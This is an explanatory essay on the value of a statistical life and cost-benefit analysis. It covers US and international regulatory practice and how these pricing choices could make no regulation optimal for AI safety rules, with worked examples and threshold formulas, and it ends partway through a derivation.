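# Pricing deaths from AI: when the value of a statistical life makes no regulation the optimal choice

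## The value of a statistical life and the cost-benefit rule

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the rate at which people trade money for small reductions in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death. Governments use it in cost-benefit analysis, which compares the benefits and costs of each option in money and selects the one with the largest net benefit. An analyst multiplies the number of deaths a rule is expected to prevent by the VSL, then subtracts the cost of the rule. The result can easily be negative, and if it is negative at every level of strictness, the best choice is no rule. Economists modelling the pandemic in 2020 reported a result of this kind, in which doing nothing is optimal if the value of life is low enough. Whether something similar holds for rules meant to prevent deaths from artificial intelligence depends a good deal on how the VSL is estimated and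 how reliable the estimate is.

The standard worked example is in EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a public web page of the US Environmental Protection Agency. Take 100,000 people and a measure that lowers each person's chance of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. Nobody can say who will benefit, but on average one person fewer will die. If these people would pay $100 each for the measure, the group as a whole would pay $10 million, and that is the VSL:

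VSL = willingness to pay ÷ change in risk = $100 ÷ 0.00001 = $10 million

Willingness to pay is the most a person would give up to remove a risk, and willingness to accept is the least they would take as compensation for bearing one. People in the example who pay $100 to avoid a tiny risk have not put a price on their own lives, and would not agree to die for $10 million. The figure also doesn't determine how much a rescue team should spend on a named person trapped in a mine. EPA found the term "value of a statistical life" misleading and proposed "value of mortality risk reduction" instead, measured in dollars per one-in-a-million chance of death. On that scale, $10 million becomes $10 per person. The agency's rules typically change a person's annual risk by 1 in 1,000 at most, and the multiplication is reliable only for changes of about that size.

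### Wages and surveys

Economists estimate the VSL in two main ways. The first is to infer it from people's behaviour, usually in the labour market. If two jobs are alike except that one kills more workers, the more dangerous job should pay more, and the extra pay divided by the extra risk gives the VSL. *Theory and methods of mortality risk valuation*, part of a global review by the OECD, describes an Australian study by Reynolds, Nahm and MacMillan (2022). They took wages from a national household survey and death rates from the country's workplace safety agency, and estimated how pay rises with risk after controlling for education, experience, union membership, workplace size and other factors. Workers at average risk earned between 0.13% and 0.44% more per unit of added risk, depending on the statistical model. These figures are consistent with a unit of one death per 100,000 workers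 and pay of around A$75,000 a year: 0.13% of that pay is just under A$100 per worker, or about A$10 million across 100,000 workers. The published estimates ranged from A$9.7 million to A$34.9 million (roughly 7 to 24 million US dollars), more than a threefold difference, even though they came from the same team and the same data.

Wage studies have other weaknesses. They leave out children and pensioners, and they mostly capture sudden accidents, whereas many regulated hazards kill slowly. Economists also use a job's recorded death rate, which may differ from the risk workers believe they are taking when they bargain over wages.

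The second way to estimate the VSL is to ask people what they would pay for a lower risk of death. Alolayan and colleagues (2017), whose survey the OECD also describes, asked Kuwaiti citizens about reductions of 1 in 10,000 and 3 in 10,000, in scenarios involving cancer and heart attacks. The answers implied a VSL of $18 million to $32 million, two to three times the values used in the United States. The researchers attributed the difference mainly to higher net incomes in Kuwait. At the lower figure, a respondent would pay about $1,800 for the 1-in-10,000 reduction. Researchers can survey people outside the workforce and describe the exact risk a policy would reduce. Surveys may be the only direct way to value the risk of death from AI, because AI is too new for there to be a long record of wages paid for bearing that risk.

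These answers may be unreliable because nobody has to pay the $1,800. *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's manual for appraising public spending, says such answers are often biased or inconsistent and tells officials to use them only when they lack robust evidence from behaviour. The Kuwaiti team did check for consistency, including whether people offered more for the larger reduction, nearly in proportion. But the team also counted only answers above zero as valid, which can only raise the average.

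Publication bias is potentially a much bigger problem, and it affects both methods. A researcher who finds that workers get no premium for danger, or a negative one, may never publish. OECD's *Meta-analysis method and preliminary unadjusted VSL estimates* cites two attempts to correct for this. Doucouliagos and colleagues found that the correction lowers the average wage-based VSL by 70–80%, and Masterman and Viscusi found a 90% reduction for surveys. Cutting a VSL of $14 million by three quarters would leave $3.5 million, and many safety rules that now pass would fail. OECD made no such adjustment, partly because the methods for detecting the bias rest on debatable assumptions about how the true values are distributed, and it knew of no official guidance that does. That seems defensible as a default, though it means the official figures may be biased upward by an amount nobody has measured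 well.

### The official figures

The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), in the version effective from March 20, 2026, sets the VSL at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026), from the Department of Health and Human Services, gives a nearly identical $14.1 million for deaths averted in 2026, with a low value of $6.6 million and a high value of $21.5 million. The range matters because a rule that prevents deaths can easily pass a cost-benefit test at the high value and fail it at the low one.

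EPA's figure is lower. Its *Mortality Risk Valuation Estimates* (2024) gives $10.7 million in 2022 dollars, the mean of a curve fitted to 26 estimates, 21 based on wages and five on surveys. The estimates range from $1.3 million to $30 million, and the newest dates from 1991. EPA concedes that they may reflect outdated attitudes to risk. Part of the difference arises because EPA has raised its base figure only for inflation, while the other two departments also raise theirs as real incomes grow. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) puts EPA's most recent working value at about $11.7 million. Since January 2026, however, EPA has put no dollar value on the deaths it prevents by cutting fine particles and ozone.

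UK government departments, including transport and health, have valued a statistical life at about £1.8 million, according to The London Economic. That is roughly $2.4 million, or a sixth of the American transport figure. The British figure is some years old, but adjusting it for inflation would close only a little of the gap.

Income accounts for some of the large difference between these two rich countries. But according to OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment*, official values in the United States and Canada exceed European ones even after adjusting for income. The usual explanation is that the Americans historically relied mainly on market behaviour and the Europeans mainly on surveys. This is probably incomplete, because when the OECD pooled studies from 2009 to 2023, the choice between the two methods made no significant difference to the results. OECD's *Recommended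 VSL estimates for policy analysis* gives nearly equal values of $8.5 million for the United States and $8.4 million for the European Union. The age of the British evidence seems to explain much of the difference. *Improving Our Understanding of Cost of Injuries on the Road*, by the transport consultancy TRL, noted that the British method for measuring willingness to pay had not changed since 1997. One academic study, covered by The London Economic, proposed replacing the £1.8 million figure with £8.59 million.

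Official values can jump when an agency makes an overdue update. New Zealand's transport agency raised its figure from NZ$5 million in 2022 to NZ$12.5 million in 2023, according to the OECD, while the country's other agencies kept much lower figures. New Zealanders' willingness to pay for a lower risk of death presumably did not increase by a factor of two and a half in a year. If the best policy depends on whether the VSL is above or below some threshold, an administrative revision like this can move a country's VSL across it.

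Some choices about how to apply the figure matter for AI in particular, including whose deaths the analyst counts and whether to adjust for age. OECD recommends scaling the VSL in proportion to national income per head, which gives a world average of $2.7 million. A rule on an AI system with users everywhere is therefore worth much more per death averted if the analyst uses the American number for all of them. Some analysts price years of life instead of lives. Kearsley gives $611,000 per year, which is $14.1 million divided by the 23.1 discounted years that a 40-year-old can expect. That method makes the death of an 85-year-old count for far less, which people argued about bitterly during the pandemic. EPA and OECD advise against adjusting the standard VSL for age, because the evidence on how it varies is mixed.

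The kind of risk also matters. EPA lists eight features that affect how people perceive a danger, including whether it is voluntary, new, man-made, controllable or catastrophic. A roofer's risk of falling differs on most of these from a member of the public's risk from somebody else's AI system. Studies generally find that control and voluntariness change what people will pay for safety, but they disagree about the direction and size of the effect. Using $14 million for a death from AI is therefore a convenient assumption, and the figure could be too high or too low.

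### The decision rule

Suppose a regulator can choose how strict to be. Call the strictness *s*, with *s* = 0 meaning no rule. Let *D(s)* be deaths averted, that is, expected deaths without the rule minus expected deaths with it, and let *C(s)* be the cost. The regulator should choose the *s* that makes this as large as possible:

net benefit = VSL × *D(s)* − *C(s)*

A full analysis would also count the injuries, illness and property damage a rule prevents, but deaths usually make up most of the benefit, and counting only them makes the logic easier to follow. Having no rule averts no deaths and costs nothing, so its net benefit is zero, and a rule is better than no rule only if its net benefit is positive.

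A hypothetical example shows how the choice changes with the value placed on a life. It compares three versions of a safety rule for an AI product, with the annual costs and deaths averted shown in the table. It uses three values of life: the American transport figure, the health department's low value and the approximate British one.

| Option | Cost | Deaths averted | Net benefit at $14.2m | Net benefit at $6.6m | Net benefit at $2.4m |
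|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | $0 | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Light | $30m | 5 | +$41m | +$3m | −$18m |
| Medium | $150m | 15 | +$63m | −$51m | −$114m |
| Strict | $600m | 25 | −$245m | −$435m | −$540m |

When a statistical life is valued at $14.2 million, the medium rule is best. The light rule also passes the test, but going from light to medium averts ten more deaths for $120 million, or $12 million each, which is less than $14.2 million. Going from medium to strict averts another ten for $45 million each, which is more. At $6.6 million the light rule is best, and at $2.4 million every version costs more than the deaths it averts are valued at, so the regulator should do nothing. The product is equally dangerous in all three columns, and the best choice changes only because the value placed on a life does.

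The usual defence of this criterion is that if benefits exceed costs, the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. In practice, they seldom pay compensation. The EPA acknowledges that the criterion ignores who gains and who loses, and treats it as one input to a decision alongside ethics, law and feasibility.

### What counts as the cost

Estimating *C(s)* involves at least as many choices as estimating the VSL. One measure is compliance spending, meaning what firms pay for the staff, testing, equipment and paperwork needed to comply. Agencies have conventions for estimating it. Kearsley suggests doubling the hourly wage to cover benefits and overheads when no better data are available, so a lawyer on $74.58 an hour costs the firm $149.16. An analyst could price the audits and documentation in an AI rule the same way.

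The other measure is output cost, the economic production lost because of a rule. It is close to compliance spending when a rule mainly uses up resources. If a company has to hire a hundred safety engineers, their wages are a fair guide to what they would have produced elsewhere. The two measures diverge when a rule stops something from happening. A one-year delay to a product requires almost no compliance spending, but the economy loses whatever customers would have made with the product that year. If the delay also discourages investment or slows the spread of new ideas, the losses continue into later years. Compliance spending could therefore severely understate the true cost of restrictions on deploying AI.

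Lost output is also a flawed measure. *The Green Book* uses opportunity cost, the value of the next best use of the same resources, and market output is only one part of social value. A free service that people like adds very little to market output. When a rule forbids a product, the economy does not lose all of that product's revenue, because its engineers and computers can do other work. Under the manual, officials assume that workers hired for a new project leave other jobs, and similar reasoning should apply in reverse when a rule closes a project.

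Cost estimates are also less certain than they look when set against statistical lives. Hubbell and Krupnick (2026) point out in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong* that analysts cannot foresee the cheaper methods firms will find once they have to comply, so cost forecasts tend to be too high. They were writing about power-plant turbines, a mature technology. Estimates of the output lost by holding back AI could be much further off, because they depend on a forecast of what AI would otherwise have added to the economy.

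### The objection to pricing lives

Many people reject this approach on principle. They argue that a life is not a commodity and that savings for a product's users do not make up for the death of somebody it kills. Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* calls the practice often controversial. Some of the controversy comes from reading "value of a life" as the price of a person, but other objections do not depend on that misreading. Willingness to pay depends on ability to pay, so the method builds existing inequality into the value it places on safety. Bystanders also have not agreed to the risk, unlike workers who take dangerous jobs for higher wages, however constrained that choice may be.

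The standard reply is that every safety budget implies a price for preventing a death, even if nobody states it. Suppose a road authority builds crash barriers that prevent one death for every $5 million spent and rejects a tunnel that would prevent one for every $50 million. Its decisions make sense only if it values preventing a death at between $5 million and $50 million. An authority that refuses to set an explicit value will probably apply a different one in each department, and could then save more people with the same budget by shifting money between departments.

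Recent American practice somewhat strengthens the reply. When the Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a dollar value on the deaths that cleaner air prevents, it kept counting the industry's compliance costs in dollars. A benefit with no price effectively counts as zero in a monetary comparison, and Hubbell and Krupnick argue that the change tilts the analysis towards weaker rules.

This seems right, but it shows only that some price is unavoidable. It gives no reason to take that price from the wages of Australian workers or the survey answers of Kuwaiti citizens, or to charge a company for imposing a risk on strangers the same amount a worker accepts for taking one. Someone who finds pricing deaths distasteful could accept the formula and insist on a VSL of $50 million. That value would make the strict rule the best of the four in the invented example above.

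## How regulators set deaths against economic cost, from air pollution to AI law

Federal agencies in the United States compare deaths with costs mainly because presidents have ordered them to. Executive Order 12866, from 1993, directs an agency to assess the costs and benefits of the available alternatives and, if it decides to regulate, to choose the approach with the largest net benefit. The agency then sends its draft to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews the analysis. President Trump has kept this order, and in February 2025 his Executive Order 14215 extended it to independent agencies, except for the Federal Reserve's monetary functions, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (2026). The extension could matter for AI because it brought in agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission,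 which could plausibly write rules on AI products.

The requirement was still in force in November 2026, judging by an essay from that month in which Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center call for exempting tax and transfer rules from it. Speck (2026) excerpts the essay in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*.

The White House budget office gives agencies instructions for the analysis in a manual called Circular A-4. As of late 2026, the September 2003 version applies. The Biden administration replaced it in November 2023, but Executive Order 14192 (Federal Register, 2025) required the budget office to revoke the replacement and reinstate the old text. The 2023 version lowered the discount rate, which analysts use to shrink future benefits before comparing them with present costs. It also counted the effects of climate change outside the United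 States. The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025) describes these changes as generally favourable to regulation. Susan Dudley, who ran OIRA under George W. Bush, thought they had politicised the analysis, and in E&E News' *Trump's 10-for-1 regs order jettisons rulemaking revamp* she calls the revocation the right thing to do.

Under the 2003 circular, agencies normally report results at discount rates of 3% and 7%. A death averted thirty years from now counts for 41% as much as one averted today at the 3% rate, and 13% as much at the 7% rate. For hazards that take decades to cause deaths, the choice of discount rate can matter as much as the choice of VSL.

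Under the ten-for-one rule in Executive Order 14192, an agency that proposes a new regulation must identify ten old ones to repeal and offset the new one's cost with savings from the old. The White House also sets each agency a yearly limit on added cost. Neither constraint depends on a regulation's benefits. When such a limit binds, it works like a surcharge on every dollar of cost, so a regulation needs a higher VSL to be worth issuing. The order exempts regulations on military, national security, homeland security and foreign affairs functions, and a government that wanted to restrict AI could probably use those exemptions for some of its rules.

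Repeals now face less analysis than new rules. In an October 2025 memorandum, OIRA promised to review most deregulatory actions within 28 days and encouraged agencies to consult it on when a repeal needs a cost-benefit analysis, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). Dudley, who had welcomed the end of the 2023 circular, worried that the memorandum would make the analysis less rigorous (GW Regulatory Studies Center).

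Courts do little to control the method. Jeff Holmstead, a lawyer at the law firm Bracewell who led EPA's air office under George W. Bush, believes that EPA must consider both benefits and costs, but that no legally enforceable requirement dictates how (Bracewell, 2026). *Guidance Is Not Enough*, a Journal of Benefit-Cost Analysis comment on the 2023 revisions, treats the barriers to putting good guidance into practice as a major concern in their own right.

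### The automatic braking rule, line by line

The method is easiest to follow in a rule that gives a number for every step, such as the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). The rule requires new cars and light trucks to brake automatically when they are about to hit a vehicle ahead or a pedestrian. The agency published it in May 2024 and gave most manufacturers until September 2029 to comply. The figures below, in 2020 dollars, compare the cost of equipping a year's new vehicles with the benefits over those vehicles' lifetimes.

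| Line | NHTSA's estimate |
|---|---|
| Deaths averted | 362 |
| Non-fatal injuries mitigated | 24,321 |
| VSL | $11.6 million |
| Software upgrade, all new vehicles | $282 million |
| Second radar sensor, 5% of new vehicles | $72 million |
| Total cost | $354 million |
| Benefits at a 3% discount rate | $7.61 billion |
| Benefits at a 7% discount rate | $6.18 billion |
| Net benefit | $5.82 billion to $7.26 billion |
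| Cost per equivalent life saved | $0.55 million to $0.68 million |

Multiplying 362 deaths by $11.6 million gives $4.2 billion before discounting, nearly twelve times the cost of the rule. Most of the remaining benefit comes from preventing injuries. Analysts count each injury as a fraction of a death, depending on its severity, and add these fractions to the deaths to get a total in "equivalent lives". Dividing the rule's total cost by the cost per equivalent life in the last line of the table gives roughly 520 to 640 equivalent lives, depending on the discount rate.

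If an official refused to count the injuries at all, the rule would cost $354 million for 362 deaths averted, or about $980,000 each, and would be worth having at any VSL above roughly $1 million. Discounting raises this break-even figure, but not by enough to matter. At 7%, the average death averted would have to lie more than 36 years in the future before the figure reached $11.6 million, and few cars last that long. The rule also passes at the British VSL of about $2.4 million and the OECD's world average of $2.7 million. The argument over the correct VSL decided the outcome in the hypothetical example with the light, medium and strict rules, but it makes no difference to whether this rule is worth having.

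The rule costs little because most new vehicles already had automatic braking. Twenty manufacturers promised in 2016 to fit it voluntarily, and NHTSA found that about 90% of new light vehicles made in 2022 had some version of it. But the promise covered only low speeds, and most deaths happen in crashes above 25 miles an hour. NHTSA also doubted that the market would supply automatic braking for pedestrians as quickly, since it protects people other than the car's buyer. People harmed by somebody else's AI system are in the same position as those pedestrians. In its 2023 proposal, NHTSA assumed that new software would be enough. After commenters objected, it added the cost of radar sensors, which raised its estimate by a quarter.

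The calculation did not decide whether there would be a rule, because Congress had already directed the Department of Transportation, in the 2021 infrastructure law, to require automatic braking. NHTSA still had discretion over details such as the deadline, and it dropped a plan to phase in the requirements over three to four years because it judged that the technology needed more time. The net benefit was so large that it is hard to imagine a plausible revision of the analysis showing that the mandate cost more than it was worth. The tests of the method are rules where the value of the deaths averted is close to the cost, or where the agency leaves those deaths out of its calculation.

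### When the deaths have no price

In January 2026, EPA decided to stop putting a dollar value on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone, announcing the change in its economic analysis of a rule on gas turbines at power plants. The agency said its earlier estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision", especially now that emissions have fallen and the remaining effects are harder to measure. It said it would keep counting tonnes of pollution until it was confident enough in its models to value the health effects. EPA gave no dollar figure for the final rule's health benefits, although it had estimated long-term benefits of up to $670 million for an earlier version proposed in 2024, according to E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*.

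It did come with a cost. Health Policy Watch's *Monetary Cost of Air Pollution's Health Impacts Dropped from EPA Assessments* puts this at roughly $22.6 million a year. With the deaths unpriced, the VSL in the decision rule is in effect zero:

net benefit = $0 × deaths averted − $22.6 million = −$22.6 million

If an agency puts no dollar value on deaths averted, its cost-benefit result is the same whether the rule saves nobody, ten people or ten thousand. At EPA's recent working value of about $11.7 million per death, averting two deaths a year would have been enough to cover the rule's cost. If the agency compares several degrees of strictness without valuing deaths, each stricter version looks worse than the last because only the cost grows, so the best choice is always no rule.

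When EPA tightened the national standard for fine particles in 2024, it announced that the change would prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths, with net health benefits of up to $46 billion in 2032 and as much as $77 of benefit for every dollar spent. Those figures imply a cost of about $600 million. If the analysis left out the health benefits, it would show a net loss of that amount, even though the rule would prevent just as many deaths.

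This argument has two limits. First, leaving deaths unpriced makes a rule fail the monetary comparison only if its other priced benefits are smaller than its costs. If NHTSA had valued deaths at zero but kept the injuries, the braking rule would still have shown a net benefit of more than a billion dollars. Second, an agency can adopt a rule that fails the comparison. EPA's turbine rule slightly strengthened the limits on nitrogen oxides even though the analysis put a dollar value only on the costs. Officials can look at the tonnes of emissions avoided and decide that the reduction is worth $22.6 million, but nobody outside the agency can then check what value they put on a death.

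Hubbell and Krupnick of Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, examine each of EPA's reasons. EPA had disclosed the uncertainty for decades, publishing confidence bounds and alternative estimates from different epidemiological studies. In the 2000s, after the National Academies recommended better treatment of uncertainty, it also surveyed experts on how strongly particles affect mortality. In its turbine analysis, EPA spent six lines on the uncertainty in costs and conceded that its estimates might be too high, but still reported the costs in dollars. Under the 2003 circular, which this administration brought back, agencies should report the full range of possible benefits and costs. Hubbell and Krupnick seem right to object that EPA treated the two differently, since uncertainty is as much a reason to leave out the costs as the benefits.

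EPA has a stronger case about very clean air, because its estimates become less certain at concentrations well below those in the underlying studies, as the agency had acknowledged in earlier analyses. But zero is also a point estimate, and it is much more precise than the evidence supports. An analyst can instead give a wider range, or separately report the deaths averted in places that already meet the national standard, as EPA used to do.

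Joe Goffman, who led EPA's air office under President Biden, argues instead in Bloomberg Law's *Move to Mute Air Rule Health Costs Eases Deregulation* that the old figures helped the public understand what a rule was worth, and that the change deprives people of this. Deaths averted by cutting fine particles and ozone have accounted for most of the measured benefits of all federal regulation in recent decades, so EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the largest group of deaths that American regulators had been pricing.

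### Repealing a rule

The same omission makes repeals look better than they are. When an agency repeals a rule, the costs that companies no longer pay become the benefit, and the deaths that the rule would have averted become the cost:

net benefit of repeal = costs saved − VSL × deaths no longer averted − other benefits lost

If the last two terms are zero, repealing any costly rule is a gain, and the gain is largest for the most expensive rules.

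Administration officials claimed in 2026 that ending the greenhouse gas standards for cars and trucks would save Americans more than $1.3 trillion. *EPA's Misleading Claim of $1.3 Trillion in Deregulatory 'Savings'* (McDonald, 2026) found that this figure leaves out every benefit of the standards, and that by one of EPA's own calculations the repeal could cost billions. *The True Cost of Scrapping Vehicle Emissions Standards* (Knowledge at Wharton, 2026) covers a later analysis that corrected the agency's assumptions and accounting errors and found a net loss of $670 billion instead of the net benefit EPA had projected.

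Deaths account for only part of that swing, because the Wharton analysis changes several assumptions at once and greenhouse gas standards have benefits besides longer lives. The dispute still shows that a decision can depend on which effects an analyst includes, and not only on whether a statistical life is valued at $2 million or $14 million. The same problem arose in 2018, when researchers at Resources for the Future looked at rules that the first Trump administration was considering for repeal, including a 2016 rule on emissions from oil and gas operations. Counting only the industry's savings favoured repealing that rule, but counting its benefits as well favoured keeping it. Farber (2026), in *Regulatory Blind Spots*, sees a general pattern of agencies overlooking key benefits of the rules they are rolling back.

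### Which AI rules have deaths to price

This method suits some AI rules much better than others, and it suits vehicle rules best. The braking standard already covers a machine that acts when the driver fails to, and NHTSA priced the deaths it would prevent in the usual way. The Department of Transportation's guidance on the VSL applies just as well to a rule on driverless cars. Analysts have crash records to work from, and a death caused by software counts the same in the formula as one caused by a drunk driver.

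At the other extreme, California's rules on automated decision-making cover decisions about such things as jobs, loans and housing. When a faulty program turns someone down for a flat, the loss is real, but very little of it is an increased risk of dying, so the VSL measures almost none of it. An analyst would need other prices for a lost job offer or an unfair refusal of credit, and regulators have no official figures for those comparable to the VSL.

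The European Union's AI Act covers both kinds of harm, because it aims to protect health and safety as well as fundamental rights. An analyst could in principle price the deaths that a safer medical device would prevent, but would struggle to price a wrongful arrest after a false match by facial recognition. A comparison that includes only amounts in euros would leave out the wrongful arrest, just as the particles from gas turbines were left out. Advocates of strict AI rules therefore have reason to be wary of a purely monetary comparison even where the VSL is high, since it would leave out many of the harms they worry about.

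### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define catastrophic AI risk by both casualties and dollars. The laws apply to developers of the most advanced models, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) summarises them as requiring companies to mitigate catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if it could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. In California, the casualties or damage must arise from a single incident.

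Dividing $1 billion by 50 gives $20 million per person. This figure does not show that California values a life at $20 million, even though it falls within the health department's VSL range of $6.6 million to $21.5 million.

The definition counts deaths and serious injuries alike toward its 50 people, so reading it as a price would mean valuing a shattered leg as highly as a death, which no agency does. It also doesn't add deaths and property damage together, as a price would allow. An incident that killed 49 people and destroyed $990 million of property would fall short of both cut-offs, although at $20 million a life the harm would come to almost $2 billion. An incident that killed 5,000 people would meet the definition just as one that killed 51 would, while a VSL would put the loss of life about a hundred times higher.

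The number in SB 53's definition marks the point at which a risk becomes serious enough for the law's duties to apply. The definition doesn't compare deaths with the cost of preventing them. This reading fits the penalties, which, as Anterola and colleagues point out, apply only when a developer fails to follow its own safety framework. A company that followed its framework and still contributed to 60 deaths would not owe the state $1.2 billion under this law, though the families might sue. At most, the definition suggests that legislators thought 50 casualties and $1 billion of damage were both bad enough to deserve a developer's attention, and even that may read too much into two round numbers.

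### Putting casualties and dollars on one scale

Anterola and colleagues do use a VSL to connect deaths with dollars. The problem they want to solve is that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have each published thresholds for dangerous capabilities, in wording so different that outsiders can't easily tell whose is stricter. For misuse of AI, they propose to translate the thresholds into expected harm:

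expected harm = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

They measure harm from cyberattacks in dollars and harm from biological attacks in casualties. Comparing the two requires an exchange rate, for which they cite the Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life (VSL).

At the department's current figure of $14.2 million, 50 deaths come to $710 million, and it takes about 70 deaths to reach $1 billion. So for deaths, the casualty cut-off in SB 53 is stricter than the dollar cut-off. At the British figure of about $2.4 million, 50 deaths come to only $120 million, and it takes more than 400 to reach $1 billion. The earlier division shows only that the two cut-offs match when the VSL is exactly $20 million.

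The researchers are cautious about using the conversion. They keep their biological model in casualties, which they compare directly with the 50-person cut-off, because a VSL would add a number that people could dispute. That seems sensible when the law already supplies a cut-off in the right unit. They also found too little evidence on biological attacks to estimate how often they would happen or how many people each one would harm, so there is no casualty estimate to convert yet.

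On the central assumptions of Anterola and colleagues, public access to the most advanced models of mid-2026 would add about $68 billion a year to the harm from cyberattacks. This is far above the $1 billion in SB 53, but SB 53 refers to a single incident, while most of the $68 billion comes from many small losses spread over a year. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this difference and use the $1 billion only as a rough guide to scale. Their estimate is also uncertain because it scales with an estimate of worldwide cybercrime losses of $500 billion a year, which could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and many of the other inputs are the researchers' own guesses.

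The framework estimates the harm averted by restricting a model's release, which corresponds to VSL × *D(s)* in the decision rule, but it has no counterpart to the cost term, *C(s)*. It assigns each way of releasing a model a multiplier, with ordinary public access set at 1, restricted access below 1 and freely downloadable models possibly above 1. The harm averted is the difference in expected harm between a looser release and a stricter one. To keep expected harm under $1 billion a year on the central assumptions, a developer would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of the level under public access. That restriction could shut out many legitimate customers, and the framework does not count the output they would have produced with the model. Anterola and colleagues do not offer the framework as a way to decide on releases, and without a figure for that lost output it could not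 show whether a restriction was worth its cost, whatever value was placed on a life.

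## The threshold below which no regulation is optimal

A regulator can calculate a rule's cost per death averted by dividing its estimated cost by the estimated number of deaths it would avert. The lowest cost per death averted among the available rules is the threshold value of life. Having no regulation is optimal exactly when the VSL is at or below this threshold.

In the hypothetical example with three versions of a safety rule, the light version costs $6 million per death averted, the medium one $10 million and the strict one $24 million, so the threshold is $6 million. The health department's low value of $6.6 million is just above the threshold, and the British figure of about $2.4 million is well below it.

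The proof takes two lines. Suppose each available rule *r* costs a positive amount *C(r)* and averts *D(r)* deaths:

VSL × *D(r)* − *C(r)* ≤ 0 exactly when VSL ≤ *C(r)* ÷ *D(r)*

so no rule beats doing nothing exactly when VSL ≤ the smallest *C(r)* ÷ *D(r)* among the available rules

The proof leaves out rules that avert no deaths, because they cost money and are worse than doing nothing at any VSL. If strictness varies continuously, the rules may approach the smallest ratio without reaching it. The threshold determines whether to regulate, but not how strictly. At a VSL of $14.2 million, the medium rule is the best of the three, although the light rule costs less per death averted.

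The White House's *Executive Order 12866* (1993) directs agencies to assess "the alternative of not regulating" along with the other options.

Economists have long used similar cutoffs. Weinstein and Zeckhauser (1973), in *Critical Ratios and Efficient Allocation*, considered an agency with a fixed budget and more projects than it can afford. The agency should rank the projects by net benefit per dollar and fund them from the top until the money runs out. The ratio at which it stops is the "critical ratio". In their example, the agency funds two projects in full and two-thirds of another. This works because they assume every project is divisible with constant returns, so two-thirds of the money buys two-thirds of the benefit. Many safety rules don't meet this assumption, and the shape of their costs strongly affects what happens at the threshold.

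### When the first dollar buys too little

Take a hypothetical AI product that kills 40 people a year. If a safety rule costs *x* million dollars a year, 40·exp(−0.002*x*) deaths remain, which means that each extra million removes about 0.2% of the deaths that are left. The rule averts

*D(x)* = 40 × (1 − exp(−0.002*x*))

and one more million averts a further 0.08·exp(−0.002*x*) deaths. The first million does the most good. It averts 0.08 deaths, a rate of one death per $12.5 million, and every later million averts fewer. The average cost per death is therefore always above $12.5 million, and gets close to it only when spending is close to zero. The threshold is 1 ÷ (40 × 0.002) = $12.5 million.

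At a VSL of $10 million, the first million dollars buys $800,000 worth of safety and later millions buy less, so the best amount to spend is zero. Above the threshold, the regulator should keep spending until the last million averts deaths worth exactly $1 million:

VSL × 0.08 × exp(−0.002*x*) = 1, which gives *x* = 500 × ln(VSL ÷ 12.5)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. At a VSL of $14 million, optimal spending is about $57 million, which averts 4.3 of the 40 deaths. Averting those deaths is worth $60 million, so the net benefit is only about $3 million. At a VSL of $12.6 million, the regulator should spend just $4 million. Optimal spending therefore rises gradually from zero as the VSL passes the threshold.

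EPA would do nothing about this product because its recent working value of a statistical life, about $11.7 million, is below the threshold. The U.S. Department of Transportation, which uses $14.2 million, would spend about $64 million. *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones, 2025) derives the same kind of condition for extinction risk, where spending nothing is optimal if the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety.

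When a product is already safe, even the first dollar spent on regulation can save too few lives to be worthwhile. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Denial of Petition for Rulemaking; School Buses* (2011) rejected a request to require lap and shoulder belts on large school buses. American school buses carried 23 million children, and about five school-age occupants died in crashes each year. NHTSA estimated that belts would save about two lives a year and prevent some 1,900 injuries, nearly all of them minor or moderate. It estimated the cost at $23 million to $36 million per equivalent life saved, compared with the Department of Transportation's 2012 VSL of $9.1 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Rejects School Bus Seat Belts* reported that a National Research Council panel had reached the same conclusion in 1989, based on an estimate that it would cost $40 million to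 save an average of one life a year.

NHTSA's estimate favored belts because it assumed that every child would wear one correctly on every trip. In an Alabama pilot project, about 61.5% of pupils wore them. If the benefits fell in proportion to use, the cost would be roughly $37 million to $59 million per equivalent life.

The agency based its decision on the legal test of whether the buses posed an unreasonable risk of death or injury, not on a comparison with the VSL, and concluded that such a risk had not been shown. It also worried that higher bus prices would mean fewer buses and more children travelling in cars driven by teenagers. An analysis that NHTSA called illustrative estimated that this would cause 10 to 19 extra deaths a year. If that is right, requiring belts would lead to more child deaths than it prevented, and no VSL, however high, could justify it.

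### When a rule has a fixed cost

Suppose the rule for the AI product also needs a testing laboratory, which costs $100 million a year to run regardless of how much else the regulator spends. At low levels of spending, the cost per death averted is very high, because the laboratory's cost is spread over only a few averted deaths. It falls as the regulator spends more, then rises again as the cheap safety measures run out. The threshold is the lowest cost per death averted, which takes three steps to find.

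The laboratory does not change the benefit of spending an extra million dollars, so if the regulator acts at all, the best *x* is still 500 × ln(VSL ÷ 12.5), in addition to the $100 million for the laboratory.

Write *u* for VSL ÷ 12.5. With the best *x*, 40 ÷ *u* deaths remain, and substituting this into the decision rule gives

net benefit = 500 × (*u* − 1 − ln *u*) − 100

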